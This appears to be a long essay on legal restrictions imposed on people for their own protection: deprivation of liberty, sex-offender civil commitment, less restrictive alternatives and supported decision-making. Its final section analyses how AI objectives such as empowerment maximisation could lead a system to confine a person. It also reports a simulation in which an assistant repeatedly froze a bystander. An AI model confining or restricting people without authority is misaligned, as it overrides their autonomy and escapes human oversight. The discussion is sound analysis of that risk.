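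Assessors must now also consider the severity, length and purpose of the restrictions and how normal the setting is, and compare the whole arrangement with a prison cell. Kelly, Butler-Cole and Ruck Keene (2026) note in *The Attorney General for Northern Ireland's Reference (Deprivation of Liberty)* that the justices thought neither MIG nor her sister MEG, who lived in a small home where staff sometimes restrained her, had been deprived of her liberty after all. The safeguards also generally exclude people too disabled to form a wish to leave, on the reasoning that nobody is preventing them from doing anything.

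Suppose Irene lives in an English care home with a keypad on the door. She probably has a right to a yearly authorisation now if she rattles the door every evening and asks for her coat, but probably not if she chats to the staff and calls the place home. Under government guidance, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), staff should treat any objection, including pushing carers away, as a sign of deprivation, and should refer doubtful cases to the council. The guidance also warns that fear, sedation or not wanting to be a burden can keep a person quiet.

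The court had good reasons. Calling MIG's foster home a place of detention stretched the word well beyond its ordinary meaning, and assessing contented people took time away from people in HL's position. HL would probably still qualify, because the hospital had sedated him and kept away the people he wanted to be with. ADASS (2026), which represents directors of adult social services, expects the system to concentrate on a smaller group who are unhappy with their care.

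Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court overrules Cheshire West judgment on deprivations of liberty* (2026) reports that three charities that took part in the case called the ruling "the biggest rollback of disability rights in a generation". *The Discipline of Reasons* (Wells, 2026) argues that the ruling arguably allows a breach of Magna Carta's guarantee against detention without lawful authority. A more practical worry is that care home staff, who are usually the first to judge whether Irene is content, are busy and have to justify keeping the door locked. For this reason, the majority in *Cheshire West* wanted an outsider to check even on happy residents. The 2026 court replied that a wish for regular reviews does not justify stretching the meaning of "deprivation of liberty". That is convincing as law, but Parliament has not yet created another review for the people who lost theirs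 under the ruling.

The justices accepted that it can be hard to tell whether a disabled person consents, and said that assessors should not infer consent where there is serious doubt. Terri Lee Halderman stopped speaking at Pennhurst, and a hurried visitor could have mistaken her silence for acceptance. English judges are still working out the details of the new test, and Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *November 2026 Mental Capacity Reports and post-AGNI case tracker* (2026) announced a running table of decisions under it. Because the reference involved no individual claimant, nobody can take this ruling itself to the European court.

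### Commitment after a prison sentence

About 20 American states can commit people convicted of sexual offences after they finish their prison sentences. States justify this as protecting the public rather than the person confined, so it is not a precedent for paternalism. It is relevant here because some of these states release hardly anyone, even though their laws provide yearly reviews, lawyers and high standards of proof.

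Washington State passed the first modern law of this kind in 1990, a year after Earl Shriner raped and mutilated a seven-year-old boy. The state had released Shriner at the end of an earlier sentence despite officials' fears. Kansas followed in 1994 and first used its law against Leroy Hendricks, who had been molesting children since the 1950s. Hendricks told the jury that he could not control the urge when he got "stressed out" and that only his death would ensure he never molested a child again.

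In *Kansas v. Hendricks* (1997), the US Supreme Court upheld Hendricks's commitment by five votes to four. Justice Thomas held that the law was not punishment, so Kansas had not punished Hendricks twice for the same crimes. One of his reasons was that a court order could confine a person for no more than a year before the state had to prove its case again. Justice Breyer, dissenting, pointed out that Kansas had offered Hendricks almost no treatment until after his prison term, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of treating people.

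In *Kansas v. Crane* (2002), the court added the condition that the state must prove the person has serious difficulty controlling his behaviour. This is supposed to separate him from an ordinary criminal who may offend again. The principle makes sense, but a committed man can offer little evidence of self-control at a review, because the panel learns almost nothing about how he would behave outside from even 20 years of perfect behaviour in a building with no children.

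Hendricks was still in state custody in 2007, despite the yearly limit that had reassured Justice Thomas. Monica Davey and Abby Goodnough reported in *The New York Times* that year that he was 72, had diabetes and had suffered a stroke. Kansas had tried to move him to a group home in 2005, but local opposition forced the state to take him back.

### Minnesota

Minnesota commits more people per resident under these laws than any other state, according to Mitchell Hamline School of Law (2024). By September 2023 the state had committed 946 people to its programme and fully discharged 21. At least 94 had died there. Of the roughly 747 people inside, 74% had been there for more than ten years.

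Releases have sped up since. The *MSOP Fact Sheet* (2025), a leaflet from the EndMSOP Coalition, a campaign group, lists 28 full discharges by February 2025. The Minnesota Sex Offender Program's *Client Statistics* (2026) gives 52 as of 7 October 2026, with another 74 people living in the community under supervision. But the programme held 758 people, slightly more than in 2023, because new commitments have kept pace with releases. Their average age was 54, and the oldest was 92.

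If both counts are right, courts ended 24 commitments in 20 months. That is about 14 a year, or less than 2% of the more than 830 people committed. At that rate the average commitment would last over 50 years, so most people would die while still committed. Supervised release lets people leave the facility sooner, but the state can recall them.

Someone held under Minnesota's commitment law can petition for release, and a three-judge panel decides. If he presents enough evidence to make a plausible case, whoever opposes his release must prove by clear and convincing evidence that he should stay. This burden of proof favors him, but it helps only if his case reaches the panel, and nobody is required to start the process for him. *Minnesota Statutes § 253D.31* (2026) also forbids discharge unless the panel is satisfied that he can adjust to life outside. Prison Legal News notes that Minnesota,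 unlike other states with such laws, does not regularly review whether the people it holds are still dangerous.

The Minnesota Sex Offender Program's *Frequently asked questions* (2026) describes treatment as voluntary, but also lists progress in treatment among the factors the panel considers. A man who refuses treatment will therefore probably remain confined.

Politicians made release even harder. In 2003 Governor Tim Pawlenty, a Republican, ordered state agencies not to discharge anyone from Minnesota's commitment programme for sex offenders unless the law or a court required it. Later that year a man kidnapped and killed a student, Dru Sjodin, after the state had let him leave prison without seeking his commitment. Referrals for commitment then rose steeply. Governor Mark Dayton, a Democrat, renewed the order in 2011, according to the Minnesota Legislative Reference Library. The Minnesota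 Office of the Legislative Auditor's *Civil Commitment of Sex Offenders* (2011) found that the programme's costs had nearly tripled in six years and that it had never discharged anyone.

People confined in Minnesota's sex offender programme sued, and in June 2015 federal judge Donovan Frank ruled for them after a six-week trial. In *Karsjens v. Jesson* he called the programme "a punitive system" that detained people indefinitely without the protections of criminal law. The following year a state panel ordered the programme's first unconditional release. Eric Terhaar, the man released, was 26, and the state had committed him for things he did between the ages of 10 and 14, according to Prison Legal News' *First Unconditional Release from Minnesota's Sex Offender Program*.

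An appeals court reversed Frank's decision in 2017, holding that he had applied too strict a test and that the law needed only a rational connection to public safety. The judges found that the law met this standard, partly because people committed under it can petition for release. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, so the programme remains lawful. Although the plaintiffs lost, most of the releases have come since the lawsuit began. Publicity and the threat of a court order may have led to more releases than the review procedure had in 20 years.

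### Would they have reoffended?

Washington State produced some evidence by accident, much as New York had with the Baxstrom patients. Officials recommended 135 men for commitment, but prosecutors decided not to pursue their cases and the men went free. Cheryl Milloy followed them for six years in a 2007 study for the Washington State Institute for Public Policy. Courts convicted 23% of them of a new sexual felony, and 77% had no such conviction. The 23% is several times the usual rate for men leaving prison after sexual offences, so the officials had picked out a dangerous group. Prosecutors may have dropped the weaker cases, which would mean that the men who were committed were more dangerous than these.

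Grant Duwe, a researcher at Minnesota's corrections department, estimated in 2014 that about 9% of a group of men committed in the state between 2004 and 2006 would have been convicted of another sexual offence within four years of release. On these figures, Washington has to hold about four people, and Minnesota about 11, to prevent one of them from being convicted again in that time.

States reply that convictions miss most of the harm because many victims never go to the police. If only one in three men who reoffended were convicted, Milloy's 23% would become 69%, and most of the group would have hurt someone. Nobody knows what share of reoffenders are actually convicted. This is the states' best argument, and critics don't answer it when they treat reconviction rates as reoffending rates.

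Officials also argue that they commit only a small share of people leaving prison after sexual offences, and that without these laws legislators would lengthen everyone's sentences instead. Minnesota's human services department told Minnesota Lawyer (2024) that its programme follows current best practice and is a recognised leader in treatment. It is easy to see why voters agree, given Hendricks's testimony and the injuries to Shriner's victim.

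These arguments justify committing a man at 35 better than they justify still confining him at 75. In 2002, R. Karl Hanson pooled data on ten groups of released offenders and found that fewer than 4% of those released after the age of 60 were convicted of another sexual offence. Minnesota holds 138 people over 65. They were chosen as high-risk, so their reoffending rate may be higher than in Hanson's groups, but the state could find out by reassessing them every year.

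Minnesota's programme also takes money from other ways of preventing abuse. *Since 2012, Minnesota has spent $1.3 billion on an illusion of safety* (Janus, 2026) puts the programme's cost at $1.3 billion over 14 years, or about $93 million a year. Mitchell Hamline School of Law found that the state had recently spent less than 2% as much on preventing sexual harm before it happens.

### *M. v. Germany*

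Germany similarly allows preventive detention after a prison sentence for people convicted of serious violent or sexual crimes. In 1986 a court in Marburg sentenced a man known as M. to five years in prison for attempted murder and robbery, and ordered preventive detention afterwards. At that time a first order could last no more than ten years, so he expected to be released in 2001. In 1998 parliament abolished the limit, even for people already detained, and the courts kept him in detention.

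The European Court of Human Rights ruled in M.'s favour in *M. v. Germany* in December 2009. The Marburg court had ordered his detention under a law with a ten-year limit, so its judgment could not justify holding him longer than that. The European court also decided for itself whether the detention was a penalty, regardless of how German law classified it. M. lived in a wing of an ordinary prison with a few extra privileges and little special therapy, and the court concluded that this was a penalty, which a state may not increase after the crime. The US Supreme Court had considered much the same question in *Hendricks* and given far more weight to the legislature's classification.

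In 2011 Germany's constitutional court struck down the whole preventive detention scheme and told parliament to write a new one. Under the law that took effect in 2013, detention must be clearly different from prison, with larger rooms and individual therapy. Therapy must start during the prison sentence, so that detention afterwards might not be needed. Courts must review each case every year instead of every two, and every nine months after the first ten years. A court can order release on the ground that the institution has failed to offer proper treatment.

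The last rule gives the institution a reason to treat people, whereas in Minnesota a client who makes no progress stays confined. But Germany can still detain some people beyond the original limits on their detention if they have a mental disorder and pose a high risk of committing the most serious crimes. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *Ilnseher v. Germany* (2018) because the new centres offered real treatment.

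German courts released dozens of men after the 2009 ruling, and police in some cities followed them around the clock for months. The surveillance was expensive and frightened the neighbours, but it let the men live outside detention. Germany now has roughly 600 people in preventive detention, fewer than the 758 in Minnesota's programme, though Germany has more than 14 times Minnesota's population. This comparison understates how many people Germany confines, because it also holds thousands of offenders in secure psychiatric hospitals under separate orders, and some of them would probably be in Minnesota's programme if they lived there.

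## Less restrictive alternatives and supported decision-making

Reviewers usually choose between keeping a restriction and ending it, although many of the people in front of them need something in between. Under the rule of the least restrictive alternative, a court may restrict someone only if no milder measure would meet the need. American lawyers usually trace the rule's use in commitment to the case of Catherine Lake, whose situation resembled Irene's.

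### Catherine Lake

In September 1962 a policeman found Lake, who was 60, wandering in Washington, DC. She had no money and could not remember her last address. Doctors diagnosed a brain disease associated with ageing, and a court committed her to St Elizabeths Hospital. A psychiatrist testified that she was no danger to others and would not hurt herself on purpose. But she tended to wander off. She had once been missing for about 32 hours and come back with a minor injury, which she blamed on boys who had chased her. The psychiatrist thought she needed "attention" rather than constant medical supervision, and did not object to her living in a nursing home.

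Lake asked the courts to free her, and in 1966 a federal appeals court voted five to four to have the trial judge look for less restrictive alternatives to her confinement. In *Lake v. Cameron*, Bazelon (1966) wrote for the majority that the state should not restrict people for their own protection more than that protection requires. The trial judge could consider an identity card that would help police take her home, visits from nurses or aides, day care, foster care, or welfare payments towards private care. Bazelon made the government responsible for finding alternatives because Lake had no means of learning what the city offered.

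Warren Burger, who later wrote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Addington*, dissented. He thought the majority was asking judges to do the work of social agencies, and pointed out that Lake had asked for release, not for a different institution. He also observed that confinement in a rest home with a pleasant name takes away as much freedom as confinement in a hospital. A nursing home is therefore not necessarily a mild option for Irene.

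The trial judge, Leonard Walsh, held three days of hearings. Walsh (1967) explains in *Lake v. Cameron* why the search failed. The hospital's own foster homes would not suit someone who wandered, another public home had no power to keep people in, and welfare payments would not cover a private nursing home with enough supervision. One official testified that people with similar diagnoses were living in nursing homes and foster homes at public expense, but she was not speaking about Lake specifically. Walsh concluded that only St Elizabeths could look after Lake. She was still in its closed ward more than four years after the policeman had found her.

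### When there is nothing milder

The rule could not help Lake because it only applies to a choice among options that exist. Bazelon had expressly left open what should happen if the search found no alternative. Judge Skelly Wright, who voted with him, would have gone further because he thought the evidence did not justify confining Lake full-time at all.

The result also depended on how Walsh described her need. He decided that she required constant supervision comparable to what she already had, which ruled out the identity card and day care. A judge who defines a patient's need by the care the hospital already provides is unlikely to find a less restrictive alternative that meets it.

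In Irene's invented example, her chance of a serious injury over the next year was 10% at home and 4% in a nursing home. If a daily aide and a stove that turns itself off would reduce her risk at home to 5%, a judge who accepts that risk will choose the aide, while one who insists on 4% will choose the nursing home. The rule does not settle which figure is right, but the earlier calculation helps. The nursing home removes only one percentage point more risk than the aide, so to justify it, the injury would have to be at least 100 times as bad for Irene as the extra burden of living there. Without the aide, it would have to be only about 17 times as bad. The nursing home is therefore much easier to justify if her county has no aides to send, even though Irene's own condition is the same.

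The Supreme Court has never made the least restrictive alternative rule a constitutional requirement for commitment, but most states now require some consideration of alternatives. In guardianship cases, Minnesota law requires judges to confirm that nothing less restrictive would work before they appoint a guardian. The Minnesota Department of Human Services' *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota* (2025) cites a survey of judicial officers who handle these cases in the state, in which only 64% said they always did so.

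### How a supported decision works

Supported decision-making is one of the milder options judges are supposed to consider, and most people already use it informally. Kohn (2021), in *Legislating Supported Decision-Making*, quotes the law professor Elyn Saks, who has schizophrenia. When Saks's 15-day emergency commitment ran out, she thought she should contest any further detention in court. Her father, a lawyer, urged her to sign in as a voluntary patient because otherwise she would probably have to report the commitment every time she applied to practise law, and she came to agree with him.

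A person can take a father's advice without a statute, but a written agreement can help when a bank or hospital doubts that the person is really deciding. The Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 84* (2026), adopted that April, is a typical statute on these agreements. Suppose Irene lived in Kansas and signed an agreement early in her dementia.

Irene would choose her own supporter, perhaps her neighbour. The supporter must be an adult and must not be under a court order to stay away from her. Irene has to sign voluntarily and understand what the agreement does. The document names the neighbour, describes the help and summarises a supporter's rights and duties for third parties. Both sign it under penalty of perjury.

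The neighbour can then collect Irene's bank statements, go with her to the doctor and help her explain what she wants. The neighbour cannot decide for her, sign for her or use her online banking. If Irene tells the bank to cancel a payment, the bank must treat this as her own instruction even if the neighbour helped her give it. The law protects people who rely on an agreement in good faith. It also lets them refuse to do so if they know somebody has reported the supporter for suspected abuse, and lets doctors refuse a step that conflicts with their medical judgement.

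Either Irene or the neighbour can end the agreement at any time with a dated, signed note. It also ends if Irene becomes incapacitated, which is when her family is most likely to seek a guardianship. While the agreement lasts, the neighbour could warn her against posting cheques to the lottery caller but could not stop her.

### Article 12

The United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, goes much further than Kansas. Under Article 12, people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else, and ratifying countries must give them access to the support they need to use it. Legal capacity is the standing to make decisions that others must recognise, which is different from the mental ability that capacity assessors test.

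The committee that monitors the convention published its interpretation, General Comment No. 1, in 2014. It told governments that poor mental capacity never justifies taking away legal capacity, and that they must abolish substituted decision-making, not merely offer support alongside it. Hamilton (2023), in *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship*, notes that the committee believes support should never amount to deciding for someone. The United States is one of the few countries that have not ratified the convention.

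Supported decision-making is hard to apply to a patient in a coma, who cannot choose a supporter or express a wish. The committee says that if nobody can establish what a person wants after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation" of his will and preferences, not on his best interests. Critics seem right to say that this is still substituted judgment, since somebody else decides whether the surgeon operates. The committee's standard does exclude a decision based only on what doctors think best, but a good substituted-judgment statute already does that.

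Dworkin and Dresser disagreed about whether to follow the earlier wishes of a person with advanced dementia or her present ones. The psychiatrist George Szmukler has suggested reading "will" as a person's lasting values and "preferences" as what they want at the moment, and usually giving priority to the will when the two conflict. Defenders of Article 12 point out that people who know someone well can understand signs that a stranger would miss. This is true of many people with severe disabilities, but it does not help when even a devoted relative can only guess what the person wants.

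Acute psychosis is harder, because the person may express a clear wish, as Irene did in January when she refused food she thought was poisoned. If her supporter follows that wish, she may starve, but overriding it means deciding for her. Melvyn Freeman and other mental health specialists warned in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that following the committee literally could deny people treatment they need and so damage their other rights.

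One reply is that the law can allow emergency help for anyone in immediate danger, disabled or not. That would justify feeding Irene on the first night, but not several weeks of treatment she refuses. Another reply is that her lasting will is to live and eat safe food, so treating her respects that will. This may well be true of Irene, but somebody has to decide that the wish she is expressing is not her real one, and that person then has much the same power as a guardian.

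### How far the laws go

No American state has abolished guardianship. Counts of states with supported decision-making laws range from 24 to about 40, depending on which laws are included. By April 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had statutes that set up formal agreements, compared with the ten states and the District that Kohn counted in March 2021. At least 18 states required courts to consider supported decision-making before appointing a guardian, or required petitioners to address it. Totals of around 40 include any law that mentions it, and Ohio and Georgia mention it only in laws about organ transplants. Pennsylvania's guardianship statute does not use the term, but Irene's judge must consider whether family, friends or others could help her decide.

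Kansas also replaced its guardianship law on 1 January 2026. According to *New Kansas Guardianship Law 2026*, a guide from the disability rights organisation DRC Kansas, courts must treat guardianship as a last resort and approve a plan for each person that limits what the guardian can do. Guardians must use substituted judgment instead of the best-interest standard, including in older cases. Under the complaints process described in the Kansas Legislative Research Department's official summary, *Uniform Adult Guardianship and Protective Proceedings Jurisdiction Act* (2025), a judge must hold a hearing if a complaint gives good reason to think the guardianship should change or end, but can ignore a similar complaint made within six months. A company that houses someone cannot be that person's guardian, which removes a conflict of interest.

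Senator Tammy Duckworth introduced the *Guardianship Bill of Rights Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate on 26 March 2026, and the Senate sent it to committee. The bill would have the federal health department write standards that make supported decision-making and similar arrangements the default. Everyone facing or under guardianship would have a right to an independent lawyer and a review at least once a year. A 30-member council would advise on the standards, with five seats for people using supported decision-making, four for people under guardianship or a similar order, and one for guardians.

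Ireland has made the largest change among these examples. Its Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act 2015 came into force in April 2023 and ended adult wardship, which rested on an 1871 statute. Adults can now appoint an assistant to help them with information, or a co-decision-maker to make decisions jointly with them. If neither is enough, a court can appoint a representative to decide for them. The act gave the courts three years to review existing wards' cases, but The Irish Times' *Supreme Court to hear appeal potentially significant to wards of court* (2026) shows that some wards were still waiting for discharge at the end of June 2026.

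The representative is a guardian with narrower powers, so Ireland has not done what the UN committee asked. The Irish Times' *Ireland will retain substitute decision-making for disabled people when ‘necessary’, UN told* (2026) reports that the government intends to keep its reservation to the convention. Irish judges are still working out when a representative is justified. Irish Legal News' *Supreme Court* reports that the country's highest court found that a lower court had misapplied the act's principles in appointing a representative for a young woman, and that the case must be heard again.

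### What the pilots found

Researchers have tested supported decision-making mostly in small pilot projects. Hamilton, who works for the National Center for State Courts, describes four:

| Pilot | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 26 | Support became a workable alternative for those who had been under guardianship |
| Massachusetts | 9 at the start | One person regained their rights |
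| Virginia | 10, half of them under guardianship | Those under guardianship said they wanted to change or end it |
| New York | 79, with 200 volunteers | Only a handful completed an agreement |

Participants who adopted the process described it as positive, and many became more confident. These results don't show what would have happened without the pilots. People who volunteer for such a project and have friends willing to help are probably easier to support than most people under guardianship.

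Minnesota has tried supported decision-making on a larger scale, paying five organisations to promote it. The state's final report covers July 2024 to September 2025. The organisations worked with 567 people who were under guardianship, at risk of it or considering alternatives, and actively helped 281 of them. They enrolled 81 people in supported decision-making programmes. Across all the services, 71 people put a less restrictive arrangement in place, regained some rights or ended a guardianship. Most of the 71 did something simpler than supported decision-making, such as signing a health care directive, and very few people signed a support agreement.

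The Minnesota Department of Human Services acknowledges that the evaluation cannot measure the programme's impact and did not examine participants' wellbeing. The figures also come from the organisations receiving the money. The report is still useful for its account of the obstacles, which included guardians who would not support ending the guardianship and people who had no friends or relatives to act as supporters. Staff helped one woman regain the right to vote and went with her to vote in November 2024, but a count of terminated guardianships would not include her case because she remained under guardianship.

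### Support and undue influence

Kohn favors supported decision-making but thinks the American statutes go further than the evidence justifies and give new powers to the wrong people. In 2021 three states (Alaska, Delaware and Nevada) let a supporter enforce a person's decision without that person taking part. Kohn imagines a supporter who dislikes one of the person's friends and keeps raising the subject until the person quarrels with the friend and says he never wants to see the friend again. The supporter then blocks the friend's number and never mentions the matter again.

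A guardian at least answers to a court, whereas most supporters need no training and file no reports. A bank that relies on a supporter usually has immunity. In Alaska, a person who wants to end a supported decision-making agreement needs two witnesses or a notary, who may be hard to reach if the person depends on the supporter for transport.

The Kansas law meets some of these objections. Supporters there owe the person a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty of loyalty, and ending an agreement takes only a signed note. But a supporter who acts in good faith is not liable for losses from a decision they helped with, and nobody routinely checks on supporters. Irene would be relying on the neighbour's honesty, as she would with a power of attorney.

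Kohn also warns against comparing guardianship as courts practise it with supported decision-making as its advocates imagine it. She would prefer laws that stop courts from appointing a guardian for anyone who can manage with support, and public services that provide that support. Supporters would not need legal powers. One woman with an intellectual disability told Kohn she feared that a new statute would make doctors less willing to listen to her unless she brought a supporter.

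### Deciding in advance

In an advance directive, people write down, while they have capacity, which treatment they would accept or refuse if they lost it. A crisis plan is similar, but the person usually works it out with the people who will have to follow it. When Paul Hruska is sober and feeling better, he might write that if he becomes suicidal again, his sister should take away his pills and stay with him, and that he would go to hospital voluntarily if she could not.

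Some people want to bind themselves more firmly, as Ulysses did when he had his crew tie him to the mast. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that she insists she is well whenever she is manic, so she may ask doctors in advance to admit her even if she protests. Dresser's objection to following old wishes in dementia is weaker here, because this woman will probably recover and can then say whether she is glad the doctors followed her request. The doctors would still have to use force on someone who is telling them to stop, and they may disagree about whether she is ill enough for the directive to apply.

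Directives that refuse treatment cause more conflict. In *Hargrave v. Vermont* (2003), a federal appeals court held that Vermont had discriminated by making it easier to override the directives of committed psychiatric patients than those of other people. In July 2026, however, an Irish High Court judge ruled invalid a woman's directive refusing psychiatric treatment even if her life was at risk, according to The Irish Times' *Mentally ill woman’s advanced healthcare directive ruled invalid by High Court* (2026).

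Randomized trials have tested whether planning ahead reduces compulsory admissions. The four in this table followed people with serious mental illness for between 12 and 18 months:

| Trial | People | Compulsorily admitted, with a plan | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papageorgiou and colleagues, London, 2002 | 156 | 19% | 21% |
| Henderson and colleagues, southern England, 2004 | 160 | 13% | 27% |
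| Thornicroft and colleagues, England, 2013 | 569 | 18% | 20% |
| Tinland and colleagues, France, 2022 | 394 | 27% | 40% |

Only the 2004 and 2022 trials found a clear reduction. If the French result is right, about eight people need to write a directive to prevent one of them from being compulsorily admitted within a year.

The quality of the planning may explain the difference. In the French trial, trained peer workers who had experienced mental illness helped people write and share their directives. In the unsuccessful 2002 trial, patients filled in a booklet with little involvement from the clinicians who would treat them later. The large English trial was meant to repeat the success of 2004, but many clinicians put little effort into the planning meetings. This explanation is plausible, but it is easy to think of after seeing the results.

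### The OCTET trial

Some governments have tried compulsory supervision outside hospital as a milder alternative to detention. Under an English community treatment order, a patient goes home but has to meet conditions, such as keeping appointments, and doctors can recall them to hospital. Tom Burns and colleagues tested these orders in the OCTET trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2013. They took 336 patients with psychosis who were leaving hospital after compulsory treatment and randomly assigned them to either a community treatment order or a much shorter period of supervised leave.

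The first group typically spent 183 days under compulsion after assignment, and the second group spent eight days. Within a year, 36% of each group had been readmitted to hospital. The 95% confidence interval for the risk of readmission runs from a 25% reduction to a 33% increase, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

Critics also pointed out that clinicians moved a substantial number of patients from one arrangement to the other, which would tend to hide any difference between the two. They noted that the trial excluded patients whose doctors were unwilling to have them assigned at random, and that because an order makes it easier to return someone to hospital, a readmission can mean that the order is working as intended.

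Two earlier American trials, in North Carolina and New York, also found no clear reduction in readmissions in their main comparisons. The North Carolina researchers found fewer readmissions among people whose orders lasted at least six months and who received frequent services. But courts had chosen whose orders to extend, so that comparison was no longer randomized.

In a 2016 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry*, de Jong and colleagues pooled the trials then available. Advance statements, which include directives and crisis plans, reduced the risk of compulsory admission by about 23% (confidence interval 2% to 40%). Community treatment orders reduced it by about 5%, which could easily have been chance.

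## AI systems that could restrict people for their own safety

A doctor, a judge, a guardian or an official imposed every restriction described so far. Software could impose some of them too. If an AI system controls Irene's door locks, stove and bank account, it can keep her indoors without a court order. Whether it would do so depends on what its developers trained it to aim for and on who can overrule it.

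### A calculation that favours confinement

Suppose developers want an AI system to protect what a person is able to do. Let b be the number of options she has in a year and s her chance of surviving each year. Let g be the discount factor, the weight the system gives to next year compared with this one. If none of these changes, her future is worth

b + b(gs) + b(gs)² + ... = b / (1 − gs)

Suppose confinement takes away a fifth of her options and halves her yearly risk of death. All the figures in this table are invented.

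| | Options (b) | Yearly survival (s) | Score if g = 0.999 | Score if g = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 10 | 99% | 910 | 168 |
| Confined | 8 | 99.5% | 1,334 | 146 |
| Free, with the main hazards removed | 10 | 99.5% | 1,668 | 183 |

If the system has to choose between the first two rows, it should confine her when g is 0.999 and leave her free when g is 0.95. The choice changes at about g = 0.985. When g is 0.999, the system barely discounts the future, so halving her risk of death nearly doubles the years it can expect her to live, which outweighs the options she loses through confinement.

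The formula has no term for whether Irene can make the decision herself, so it would score a capable mountaineer the same way.

This illustrative example makes confinement look better than it should because it assumes that the survival rate never falls with age. Under that assumption, a free person lives another 100 years on average and a confined person another 200. If the system counts only the next 40 years, freedom scores higher, 325 to 285, even when g is 0.999. Confinement scores higher only if the system counts more than a century ahead, which makes little sense for an 80-year-old.

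### Objectives built on human power

An empowerment objective rewards an AI system for preserving or increasing what people can do or bring about. Its main attraction is that the system does not have to guess what anyone wants. The original version, from 2005, measured how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. Two recent papers instead count the goals a person could reach: *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026).

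Their system estimates a person's chance of reaching each goal she might have, allowing for the mistakes people make. It combines these chances into a single measure of her power, in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty among eight outcomes has three bits of power, because 2³ = 8. When the system adds up the power of several people, it gives the most weight to those who have the least.

Much of the behaviour Heitzig and Potham expect from this objective is the opposite of confinement. The system would make binding promises about how it will react, so that people can plan around it, and would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one worked example, where people give the wrong order 10% of the time, it asks once and then obeys. They also trained a simulated robot in a small grid where a locked door kept a person from the rest of the grid. In all five training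 runs, the robot fetched the key, opened the door and moved out of the way. Nothing beyond the door could hurt anyone, so the experiment did not test what the robot would do if leaving were dangerous.

Heitzig and Potham also expect the system to be protective, withholding the means of self-harm unless it predicted that the person would most probably not use them that way. It would keep Paul's pills from him on a bad night, much as his sister would. They offer this as a hypothesis, without a formal analysis, and their main text does not discuss confinement. But the same reasoning could lead the system to lock someone's front door if the street outside were dangerous enough.

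A simplified version of their objective favours confinement more strongly than the first formula did. For one person whose options are all certain, with the adjustable parameters set to 1 and death treated as having a single option, which is no choice, the system in effect adds up 1 − 1/b for each year, where b is the number of options. Ten options score 0.9, eight score 0.875, and being dead scores 0. With the same invented survival rates, counting only 40 years, confinement scores 31.2 and freedom 29.3 when g is 0.999. Confinement also scores higher when g is 0.95. Eight options score almost as much as ten, so a small gain in survival is enough to favour confinement.

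The objective includes a protection for people with little power. At one recommended setting, the system would never take away a person's last choice between two things to give one other person, who already has such a choice, any number of extra choices. This might stop it from locking Irene up for her neighbour's benefit if confinement left her no choice, but confined people can usually still make small choices, such as what to eat. The protection also would not stop the system from confining her for the sake of her own future choices.

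Developers could avoid this problem by not measuring everything on one scale. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) define assistance so that each person has a claim to function above a minimum level in each part of life. They treat unjustified paternalism as one way for an assistive system to fail. Under such a rule, extra years of life could not compensate Irene for never going out. Somebody would still have to set the minimums, and would face a hard choice if Irene could not have the minimum of both safety and freedom.

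### Restricting one person to help another

In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI assistant affects people it is not serving. They simulated five-by-five grids containing a user, a bystander, some boxes and an assistant trained to help only the user. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected what happened, compared with when the assistant acted at random. Each row of the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which the trained assistant reduced the bystander's influence.

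| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to work out and serve the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Freezing holds the bystander still for three turns, so it is the closest thing to confinement in the experiment. In the layout the researchers examined closely, the assistant kept freezing the bystander whenever the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-serving assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowerment version already modeled those movements as random, so it had less reason to stop them. The 27% figure may make the empowerment version look better than it is, because an assistant that acts at random presumably sometimes freezes people too.

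Some of the harm came from the assistant doing nothing. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that square. An alternative objective that added the two people's empowerment together helped the bystander in 52% of the 106 layouts where the one-sided objective had done harm, and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals under this combined objective.

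These experiments do not show that an assistant would confine the person it is trying to protect. They are more relevant to a care home that buys an AI system to run its night shift, where Irene is the bystander if the developers treat the home as the user.

### What AI systems do now

In Pennsylvania, software can influence a decision to hold Irene or appoint a guardian for her, but it cannot lawfully make that decision. So far, software has mostly supplied predictions. Each month since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used a statistical model to flag the 0.1% of its patients with the highest estimated risk of suicide. A clinician then reviews their care and contacts them. In 2021, John McCarthy and colleagues linked the programme to fewer recorded suicide attempts and fewer psychiatric admissions, but not to fewer deaths.

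In 2017 Facebook began using AI to find posts about suicide, and its reviewers can ask emergency services to check on someone. Mark Zuckerberg said the following year that first responders had reached about 3,500 people this way. That number does not show how many of them were taken to hospital against their will, or whether they were better off.

Chatbot companies have had to decide when to disclose what a user has told a chatbot in confidence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, likewise calls for them to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and to give basic safety information when a life is at risk.

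Whether to contact outsiders is a separate decision. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises to notify the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to other people. For users who may harm themselves, the document describes crisis lines, encouragement to seek help and, for teenagers with linked accounts, possible alerts to parents. In *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. In legal terms, OpenAI has adopted something like the police power and mostly declined parens patriae. Pittsburgh's system is less restrained, since one call from Paul's sister can send officers to his home.

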